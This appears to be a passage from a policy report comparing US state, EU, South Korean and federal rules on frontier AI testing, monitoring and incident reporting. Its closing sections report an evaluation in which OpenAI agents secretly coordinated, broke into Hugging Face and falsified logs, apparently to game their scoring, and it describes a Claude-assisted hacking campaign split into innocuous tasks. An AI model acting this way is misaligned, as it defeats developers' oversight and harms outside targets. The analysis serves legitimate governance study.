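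Financial audits mostly avoid this problem because accountants check a company's books against accounting rules that the company did not write. A legislature could do the same for AI by setting minimum tests, or by telling auditors to judge whether a developer's framework is adequate. But fixed tests go out of date quickly, because models outgrow them and developers may train on similar questions, deliberately or not. A more durable rule would name the risks that every developer must assess and how strong its evidence must be, then let auditors decide whether its methods were good enough. That would give auditors a lot of discretion, so who they are and who pays them would matter even more.

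### Employees who know how the tests went

An auditor sees mostly what the company's records contain, while an engineer who ran the tests may also know that managers cut them short or that a worrying result was left out of the summary.

California and Illinois protect "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. The Illinois law lets employees report to the emergency management agency, the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate, but does not mention journalists.

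Large developers in Illinois must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter, except any whom a report accuses. SB 53 requires nearly the same channel.

SB 53's definition of a covered employee leaves out many people who might notice a problem. It almost certainly includes the person who runs the biology tests, but probably not a product manager who hears that the tests failed. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

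These protections also depend on how much the company has promised. An Alder employee who reports the missing test is reporting that the company broke its own framework, which violates the law. Birch has broken no promise, so its employee would need good reason to believe that the model itself posed a catastrophic danger, and an afternoon of testing might not provide the evidence.

### Europe's required tests and its power to recall a model

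Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using standardized methods that reflect the state of the art, and to carry out and document adversarial testing, or red-teaming. A developer that does no tests breaks the law regardless of its own policies.

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must usually also bring in independent outside evaluators. They can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search and find nobody qualified. They also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Each company writes its own criteria for this, so the problem Birch described partly returns, but the AI Office receives the criteria and the reasoning and can challenge them.

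Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to examine a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then tell a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a company that refuses. The Commission does not appear to have announced any restriction, withdrawal or recall of a frontier model in the first four months, but this is too short a time to conclude much. The Commission would normally ask for information and negotiate first, and developers may make changes during those talks without the public hearing of them.

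A developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a model. The developer normally submits its detailed report around the time of release, so the Commission will often be reacting to a model already in use. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, a recall can work because the company can switch off access in Europe. If the developer has published the weights, a recall can stop further official downloads but cannot delete the copies people already have.

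### Voluntary testing in Washington

The US government has moved toward testing models before release, but has left the choice to developers. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, agencies use classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government up to 30 days to examine the model before other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive it. The order says it creates no licensing or preclearance requirement.

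The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways this could leave gaps: a major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The focus on hacking also leaves a large gap, because a model that was average at hacking but unusually good at designing pathogens might never qualify. Separate agreements partly fill this gap. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release, according to Desmarais's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI already had similar agreements, though the Congressional Research Service notes that these did not provide for telling the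 public about the tests.

The public can't see the rules of the newer process either. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in August the White House went over its testing framework with leading developers but had no plans to publish it. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass. It is harder to see why the government should hide which models qualify or what happens after a bad result. Smaller laboratories were unhappy with the arrangement, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

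In September, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the audits include external ones and that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of the deal as "police yourselves".

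Although the process is voluntary, the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, according to a July brief from the Congressional Research Service. The brief treats this as a separate approach from the executive order and does not name the legal authority behind it. No law from Congress says when the government may make a developer withdraw access to a model, on what evidence, or how the company can appeal.

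### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

By June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had published plans for federal testing. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, whereas Anthropic wanted a system like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also called for standards and funding for independent evaluators, and warned against giving regulators overly broad powers. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Dario Amodei wanted Trump's order to go further by making tests compulsory for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks and for automated AI research.

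Amodei's proposal of 30 November covers training and internal use as well as release. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes his call for "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or outside organizations they license. Developers would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would give resident evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block any release, internal use or frontier training that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

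This would fill most of the gaps that Green-Lowe saw in 2023. Birch could no longer choose an afternoon's reading as its test, and a bad result could stop a release. But the outline does not define "unacceptable", and much would depend on that definition. If the law let each administration decide what the word means, one president could approve nearly everything and the next could block a model for political reasons.

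Amodei's main argument for compulsion is that voluntary restraint fails if even one company abandons it. He says in his essay that Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators, and that responsible practices spread when job candidates and customers reward them. But a company that expects to win by cutting corners can ignore that pressure, and its model could endanger people who have never dealt with the company.

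David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, often by burdening their smaller rivals. Sacks had argued in September that safety was the developers' job and that public fear was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

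The charge has some merit. Large companies can afford compliance staff, and the government would need their experts to help design the tests. If testing one model cost $5 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it, while one with $100 million would spend 5 percent. A law can limit this effect by exempting smaller companies, as the state laws mostly do. With a cutoff at $500 million in revenue, the same test would cost a covered company at most 1 percent of its revenue. Anthropic would also be giving the government power over its own most valuable models, which makes little sense as a way to gain an advantage unless it expects to pass tests that its rivals fail.

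Regulatory capture is better judged by who writes the rules and who can see them. By that standard, the White House's voluntary process looks worse than Amodei's proposal, since only selected companies know the White House's terms and smaller laboratories have complained. A law with published criteria, independent testers and a right of appeal would be harder for any one company to shape in its own favor. Congress would have to write those protections into the law, because licensed testers who depended on a few large developers for work could also be captured.

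Support for the plan is uneven. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. AIAIAI.FYI reported a day later that leaders of other large AI companies had also called for limits, and that OpenAI's leaders wanted laboratories to prove their safety measures before building smarter systems. Those statements did not endorse giving the government power to block training. Stanton interviewed two academics, one of whom expected Trump to veto any AI regulation that Congress passed, while the other thought Republicans might now cooperate on safety.

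Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further than a federal law in most areas. Under that approach, Illinois could keep its audits even if Congress required only tests. The FRONTIER Act's single national standard could instead displace the Illinois audits before the first one took place.

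## Monitoring a model after release

Tests before release show what a model can do with the tools and prompting methods available at the time. People may use the model for years afterward, and some will find abilities and weaknesses that the testers missed. Monitoring is a continuing search for such problems, while incident reporting begins once somebody has found one. A law that requires only reports depends on developers choosing to search, because those that don't will have little to report.

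### How a released model can become more dangerous

A model's weights stay the same after release unless someone retrains it, but its abilities can still grow. Programmers connect it to web browsers, databases or laboratory software. Users discover prompts that get better results, and the developer may let it use more computing power on each answer. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed improvements of this kind, along with cheap retraining. Most of them raised a model's test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, well below California's threshold, might therefore perform some tasks like one trained with 2 × 10^26. The state laws would still not cover it, because they count only the compute used in training.

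Safeguards can also fail after release. Someone who finds a prompt that gets past a model's refusals can post it online for others to copy. Some harms appear only when many people use the same model. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of recruiters at many companies screening job applications with the same few systems. An applicant whom one system treats unfairly might then face the same bias at every company, which testing the model alone would not reveal.

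### What the developer can see

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can record each request and answer, the tools the model called and the account that paid. It can also read the reasoning that many models write out before answering, even when it is hidden from customers.

Even so, it sees only part of what happens. It may know that a model wrote a program without knowing whether anyone used the program to break into a hospital's computers. Stein and colleagues note that other companies often hold the missing information. The language-learning company Duolingo, for example, received data on how customers used the product it built on GPT-4. Such companies usually expect suppliers to keep their data confidential.

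Developers publish some of what they find in threat reports. In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign it had detected in September and attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers connected Claude to ordinary hacking tools, told it they were doing legitimate security work, and split the attack into harmless-looking tasks. They targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

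The case shows why developers need to look for patterns across many requests, since each task might have seemed innocent by itself. But threat reports are a poor guide to how common misuse is, because developers choose which cases to publish and cannot describe attacks they failed to detect.

#### Models with public weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can see little of how people use the model. Stein and colleagues point out that many users run such models through cloud companies, which process the usage data and could share some of it. But people can also run them on their own hardware, where nobody else sees the requests. The developer cannot close these users' accounts or fix their copies.

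Governor Hochul acknowledged part of this problem when she signed New York's RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes her memo, which allows a developer to describe the limits of what it knows when reporting an incident involving a model that an unaffiliated party has modified.

The developer can still test its own copy of the weights with each important new tool, and can watch public forums for modified versions. If it finds a dangerous ability, it can warn those best placed to prevent harm, such as companies that sell synthetic DNA, and keep the weights of its next model private. It would be safer to offer the model only through the developer's servers at first and publish the weights after several months of monitoring, because a developer can withdraw access to its servers but cannot recall published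 weights.

### What the 2023 order left out

The 2023 order listed monitoring after release as a principle but did not require frontier developers to do it. The Biden administration did require them to report red-teaming results "on an ongoing basis", so a developer that chose to retest a released model would have had to report what it found.

Section 4.6 of the order dealt with models whose weights are widely available. It gave the Department of Commerce 270 days to consult the public and report to the president on the risks and benefits of these models, including the risk that people would remove the models' safeguards. The department's July 2024 report recommended that the government gather evidence about the models and not restrict them for now. Under this recommendation, the government would have done the monitoring, and developers would have had no new duty to help.

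### Choices for a monitoring rule

A monitoring rule has to specify what information developers must collect. Stein and colleagues divide it into three kinds: which products and industries have adopted a model, how people use those products, and what effects follow. They suggest that governments start by requesting a few figures, such as the number of users, the volume of use in each industry, and how often a model uses outside tools, which would help officials judge how far models can act on their own. These figures would not reveal one person designing a weapon, so a rule on catastrophic risk also needs screening for rare misuse and repeated tests of the model's abilities.

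The rule must also say when to repeat the tests. Fixed dates are easy to enforce, but a dangerous tool may appear the day after a test. Requiring new tests after important changes allows a faster response but relies on the developer to recognize those changes. Using both would cover more cases.

Small updates can add up, as they do with internal models, so the rule should compare each new version with the last one the developer fully assessed. If every update added 3 points to a model's score on a danger test, a rule with a 10-point trigger would require a new assessment after the fourth update. The rule should also count new tools and more computing power per answer as changes, even when the weights stay the same.

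Finally, someone must receive the findings and be able to act on them. Stein and colleagues cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which monitors medicines in use and can add a warning or remove a drug from the market. They also cite evidence that incident reporting in health care works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. They argue by comparison with other industries, where they describe monitoring as "at least partly effective". They say future research should assess how well different methods work for AI.

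### What the laws require

| Rule | Must the developer monitor? | What requires a new report on a released model? | Who receives it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 order | No | New red-teaming results, if any | The Department of Commerce |
| California, SB 53 | Only as its own framework promises | A "substantially modified" version | The public |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | As in California | As in California, though regulators may add reports | The public |
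| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California, with a yearly audit from 2028 | As in California | The public |
| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | Yes | Material changes, and usually six months passing for the most capable models | The AI Office |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Yes, for safety incidents | Summaries of the act do not specify | The Minister of Science and ICT |

#### California, New York and Illinois

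California's SB 53 requires a new public report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law does not define this phrase, but a large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. It could choose a test based only on retraining, under which new tools would never count. Even if it did not, the phrase probably does not cover an outside company's tool that leaves the model unchanged.

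A large developer must also review its framework at least once a year, but it could complete this review of its procedures without running any new tests on a released model. In its findings, the California Legislature wrote that incident reporting systems "enable monitoring of the post-deployment impacts" of AI. SB 53 therefore relies on incident reports for monitoring. Members of the public can also submit reports, which could reveal some problems that developers miss.

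New York's amended act has the same trigger for a new report and the same yearly review. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the framework requirements as copied from California's, but New York's wording differs slightly by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. This gives officials a better basis for rejecting a vague definition of a substantial change. The state's new AI office, which may add reporting requirements, could probably ask for regular test results for released models, although the act's examples mostly concern what happens after an incident.

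Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the Illinois law also leaves "substantial" undefined. The yearly audit can show whether a developer carried out the monitoring it promised, but the law does not require developers to promise any monitoring. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly does require large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. Researchers could compare successive summaries to find claims that changed without explanation.

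#### The European Union

The EU's Code of Practice contains the most detailed monitoring duties, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. Signatories agree to run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points they set in advance, and to gather information about its abilities and effects after release. The suggested methods include collecting users' complaints, paying people who find flaws, and searching forums and known malware for signs of misuse.

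Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators need the second version because safeguards can hide a dangerous ability until someone defeats them. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The exception for models similar to one already shown to be safe also applies here.

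Each signatory's report to the AI Office must name foreseeable conditions that would undermine the case for releasing the model. The signatory must update the report if one of those conditions occurs, or if the model's abilities or uses change materially. The chapter gives "access to additional tools" as an example of such a change. If the signatory itself makes the change, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

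CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter's minimum standard went "far beyond current industry practices". But developers still decide which changes are material, and the AI Office needs enough experts to challenge those decisions. When the code appeared in July 2025, the chairs who drafted the chapter recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have these duties, and warned that the EU's compute threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

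#### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers above its compute threshold to have a system that monitors and responds to safety incidents. They must submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT, according to FairNow's *What is the South Korea AI Basic Act?*. Monitoring for incidents may miss a dangerous ability that nobody has used yet, but the act's separate duty to assess risks throughout a system's life could reveal such an ability.

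Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes stricter expectations, including monitoring for unsafe behavior in real time and acting on users' feedback. These seem to apply to "high-impact" AI, a category based on uses such as health care and lending, and not to powerful models in general. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that the government's grace period rules out investigations as well as fines.

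### A dangerous ability eight months after release

Suppose a large developer releases a closed model on 1 March 2028. In its tests, the model completed 2 of the 10 steps in planning a dangerous biology experiment. Under the developer's framework, completing 6 would be too dangerous. On 1 November, another company releases software that lets the model search specialist databases and check its own plans. With this software, the model completes 7 steps, though its weights have not changed. Nobody has yet used the combination to cause harm.

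In California and New York, the developer would probably not have to publish a new report, because it has not released a modified model. It would also have no critical safety incident to report. If its framework promised new tests every six months, the developer would have to run them around 1 September and 1 March. The September test would be too early to find the problem, and the March test would find it four months after the software appeared. In Illinois, an auditor could later confirm that the developer had kept to this schedule.

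A developer that discovered the problem sooner could not keep telling customers that the model was incapable of such work, because all three states ban misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It might blame the outside software, but the state laws exclude harm from a model combined with other software only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Here the model does much of the planning, so the exclusion probably would not apply.

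If the developer had signed the EU code, it would have to watch for changes like this. Once it learned about the new software, it would have to reassess the model, update its report within a reasonable time, and send the update to the AI Office within five business days of completing it. It would also have to bring the risk back to an acceptable level, for example by blocking the software's access to the model or withdrawing the model from the market. The regular six-month update might not have helped, since the developer could have skipped it in September if nothing about the model had changed.

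In South Korea, the developer should find the new ability through its continuing risk assessment, but might not find it through the required incident monitoring, because nobody has been hurt. Under the 2023 order, the government would have learned of the ability only if the developer had chosen to test the model again.

If the weights were public, the EU developer would still have to look for the new ability and report it, but could not block the software or withdraw copies people had already downloaded.

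### Privacy and the cost to small companies

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and business plans, so screening their conversations reduces their privacy. The loss is greater because serious misuse is rare, which means most flagged conversations would be innocent. Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day with a model, and one in a million is a serious attempt at something dangerous. A program that catches 95 percent of these attempts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other conversations would find 95 real cases and flag about 100,000 innocent conversations. If employees spent two minutes on each, the company would need more than 400 full-time reviewers, who would read about a thousand innocent conversations for every real case.

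A second, more accurate program could check the flagged conversations before a person reads them. If it passed on 90 percent of the real cases and 1 percent of the innocent ones, reviewers would read about 1,000 innocent conversations a day and find about 86 real cases. The company would miss nine or ten more attempts but would intrude on 99 percent fewer innocent people. A law could require developers to run this second check and to delete innocent conversations promptly after review.

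Developers can study general patterns of use without having people read conversations. Clio, a system that Anthropic described in December 2024, uses a model to summarize conversations without personal details and sort them into groups. Analysts see only groups large enough to protect individuals' privacy. A 2025 study by OpenAI and academic economists used automated programs to classify more than a million ChatGPT conversations, so no researcher had to read them. These methods could supply most of the figures that Stein and colleagues want. They are less suited to finding a lone attacker, whose conversations would not form a large enough group to appear.

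The burden on small companies depends on the kind of monitoring. Screening costs grow with the number of users, but repeating a difficult biology test costs about the same however many users a company has. Small signatories to the EU code can send less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help with monitoring, but they still have to monitor. Governments could reduce the cost further by running some of the tests themselves.

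Exempting developers with few users would be a worse solution. Stein and colleagues note that the EU's Digital Services Act reserves some duties for online platforms with more than 45 million EU users. Such a threshold suits harms that grow with the number of users, such as biased hiring, but is much less suited to weapons risks, because a single user could cause a disaster and nobody can reliably count the users of a model with public weights.

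## Reporting incidents to the government

The 2023 order did not require a frontier developer to tell the government about an accident, a theft or a serious misuse involving its model. The order's only program for collecting reports of AI incidents covered health care. Developers did have to report their red-teaming results, so the Department of Commerce might have learned that way of an accident during a test, but not of one in ordinary use.

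Governments want incident reports so that officials can warn other likely victims and help limit the damage in the first hours or days, and so that they can compare cases over several years to see which failures keep happening. A report used for warnings has to arrive quickly and can be a few sentences long, but one that others can learn from requires an investigation that may take months.

### Events, deadlines and recipients

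The most important choice for a reporting law is which events must be reported. The law can require reports only when a model has hurt someone or destroyed property, or it can also cover near misses, in which a model came close to causing serious harm. Near misses are more common than disasters, so officials can learn from them sooner, but they are harder to define because almost any failed attempt to misuse a chatbot is a near miss of some kind.

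An unsettled definition can delay a law. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology criticized a proposed federal framework for using the phrase "critical safety incident" without agreed ways of measuring the dangers. It drew a comparison with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, the United States still had no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report under that act.

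The reporting deadline also matters, as does the point from which it is counted. That could be when the incident happens, when the company discovers it, or when the company decides that the incident meets the legal definition. The last option gives a company the most time, because its lawyers can keep investigating before they decide.

The law must also say who receives incident reports. An emergency agency can act at night and on weekends, while a specialist AI office is more likely to understand what went wrong. People whose systems or data a model has damaged also need to know, and a report to a state agency does not guarantee that anyone will tell them.

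*AI Incidents* (2025), from Georgetown's CSET, proposed that every mandatory report include the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data about the system, the people and organizations affected, and the circumstances. If every company used the same headings, officials could count similar cases across companies, which they cannot do with free-form accounts.

Finally, lawmakers must decide what to make public about an incident. A full account could reveal an unfixed weakness to attackers, but if the agency publishes nothing, other developers cannot learn from the mistake.

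### California's four kinds of incident

The working group that Governor Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 set out an approach it called "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Incident reports are one of the few ways the resulting law, SB 53, gives the state to check on developers. The California Legislature defined a critical safety incident as any of four things:

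1. "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, if this kills or injures someone.
2. "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. Loss of control over a frontier model, if this kills or injures someone.
4. A frontier model that "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer "to subvert" the company's controls or monitoring. This counts only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

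Exfiltration means copying data out of a protected system. Under SB 53, a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage is catastrophic only if it comes from a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

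A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve harm that has already happened, so the 24-hour rule applies mostly when an incident that has already hurt someone threatens to hurt more people. If a thief stole a model's weights to attack a hospital, the developer would have no duty under SB 53 to warn anyone before the attack injured a patient.

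The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The office does not have to ask on its form which model was involved, who was harmed, what caused the failure or what the company has done about it. A developer may amend its report when it learns more, but does not have to.

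Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is only required to review reports from developers. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The office or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. Starting in 2027, the office must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies.

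### How weight theft dropped out of the law

In July 2025, a draft of SB 53 required developers to report the theft or unauthorized modification of model weights even if nobody had been hurt, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news organization. On 5 September, a week before the final votes, lawmakers added the condition that the theft result in death or injury. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this among the changes that answered opponents' concerns, saying it limited some kinds of incident to "those that actually result in harm".

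When the San Francisco Public Press asked who had made individual edits, Senator Wiener's office said it could not answer. His communications director said the changes came out of talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics.

Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, thought the change removed the most useful warning. She called the theft of weights a "huge, huge red flag", because a thief who controls a model can then cause the injuries that trigger reporting under the law. The theft does come first, and by the time a stolen model has hurt someone, the copy may have been spreading for months and the people best able to trace it will be starting late.

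The wording of SB 53 suggests that its drafters did not apply the change consistently. The law's whistleblower section has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which also covers weight theft that causes property damage. If thieves used a stolen model to empty bank accounts, the theft would count as a critical safety incident for deciding which employees the law protects, but not for deciding what the company must report.

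### Reporting duties elsewhere

SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE Act, by contrast, would have required developers to report some near misses. Both listed events such as a model acting without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, and a critical failure of the controls on it. A developer would have had to report such an event if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, which in New York meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A spokesman for the New York act's sponsor told the San Francisco Public Press that the act could cover events "that haven't yet led to harm".

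Both bills gave the developer 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it, or of facts that made it reasonable to believe one had happened. The second condition prevented a company from delaying its report until it had a final internal finding.

New York's amended act replaced this list with California's definition but kept the 72-hour deadline. When Governor Hochul signed the original act, her office said the 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, which could give a company more than 72 hours after the incident itself to report it. Illinois also combines a definition close to California's with a 72-hour deadline.

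| Rule | Does it cover near misses? | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 order | No duty to report incidents | None | None |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, if they raise the risk of critical harm | 72 hours | Attorney general |
| California, SB 53 | Only deception by a model that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in urgent cases |
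| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | Yes, much as in SB 1047 | 72 hours | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | As in SB 53 | 72 hours | The state's new AI office |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in SB 53 | 72 hours | The state's emergency management agency |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious security breaches, even without injury | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
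| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Not specified in the act | None in the act | Minister of Science and ICT |

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. There is no minimum number of victims.

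The Code of Practice turns "undue delay" into fixed periods, which start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:

| Type of serious incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying of weights to an outside system | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
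| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company has twice as long to report a death as a security breach, probably because a breach can spread within hours, while it may take a week or more to find out whether a chatbot contributed to someone's death. CSIS notes that SB 53 and the EU code set deadlines according to severity, whereas the RAISE Act has a single deadline.

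Signatories must also send an update at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the chain of events, the harm and its victims, the company's response and an analysis of the cause. They must also include any related patterns found through monitoring, such as data on near misses. The EU therefore gets a record to learn from as well as a quick warning, while California requires only a short statement.

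South Korea requires companies to send the minister the results of their incident monitoring. This is closer to a regular report on how a company handles incidents than to an urgent alert.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first serious test of California's definition came in July 2026, a little over six months after SB 53 took effect. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in later that month.

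In August, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which it carried out with Redwood Research, another safety organization. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation would score them. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, reports that they also falsified parts of their activity logs.

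On 10 August, California legislators held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told them the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. His office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

For three of the four kinds of incident, Snow's answer seems right:

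| Kind of incident in SB 53 | What matched | What was missing or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Access to or theft of weights | Agents entered a company that stores other developers' models | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | The law's list includes unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control | No sign of harm anywhere near the law's scale |
| Loss of control | OpenAI lost control of its agents | No reported death or injury |
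| Deception of the developer | Agents communicated secretly and falsified logs | Whether the evaluation exempts it, and whether it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk |

A catastrophic risk is by definition a risk of harm on a huge scale, so the natural reading is that it "materializes" only when harm on that scale occurs. One could argue for a broader reading, under which the break-in also caused harm from a catastrophic risk. If hundreds of agents attacking outside companies create a real danger of a billion-dollar disaster, then perhaps any damage they do, however small, is harm from that risk materializing.

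#### The argument over deception

Deception is the only kind of incident on the list that requires no injury or damage, and it fits the Hugging Face case well. Falsifying a log is a deceptive technique, and it weakens the developer's monitoring because staff who read the log will believe something untrue.

The agents were in an evaluation, but SB 53 exempts deception of the developer only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed this evaluation to measure hacking skill, not to find out whether agents would hide their actions from the company, so the exemption would not apply.

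A better defense would be that the agents were not trying to subvert OpenAI's monitoring. METR's findings suggest they were trying to find out how the evaluation would score them. If so, they may have falsified logs to do well on the test and damaged the monitoring as a side effect. SB 53 does not explain how to judge a model's purpose.

The argument then depends on whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". There is a strong case that it did, because hundreds of agents that can coordinate in secret, get past their developer's controls and attack a real company have shown most of the abilities needed for a far more damaging cyberattack. However, Hugging Face is not a power grid or a hospital, and OpenAI might already have accounted for such abilities when it assessed the model. The law gives no baseline for measuring an increase.

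On the published facts, the break-in probably should have counted as deception, though a court could easily disagree. Snow gave his view before METR's report came out, so he may not have known about the falsified logs, and a deputy director's statement at a hearing does not settle what a law means. Bauer-Kahan, the assemblymember who led that hearing, has since said it is unclear whether any of the year's incidents met the threshold.

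#### The same break-in under the other laws

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He is probably right, because the agents acted without a user's request and OpenAI's controls failed, and both were on the bill's list. The bill did not require deception or injury, and it had no exemption for evaluations. The state would still have had to accept that the event raised the risk of critical harm, but there would have been fewer other conditions to dispute. New York's original RAISE Act would probably have covered the break-in too. Under the amended act and the Illinois law, which were not yet in force, a developer could make the same arguments as in California.

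In the EU, the code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches explicitly includes cyberattacks, so a signatory such as OpenAI would have had five days to report the attack. But the agents ran on models that OpenAI was still testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers models before release. The act's definition of a serious incident also does not mention cyberattacks, so if the agents caused no serious harm to property and exposed no personal data, OpenAI could argue that the code goes further than the act requires. The duty to report already applied in July, although the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August.

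South Korea's act probably would not have covered an unreleased model that nobody in the country was using. If the 2023 order had survived, OpenAI would have had to report the results of any red-teaming on software vulnerabilities. The July evaluation was close to that description, so the government might have received a confidential account of the break-in, perhaps in a quarterly report. The order did not require companies to report incidents, but it could still have produced more information about this one than SB 53 did.

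#### Relying on the company's own account

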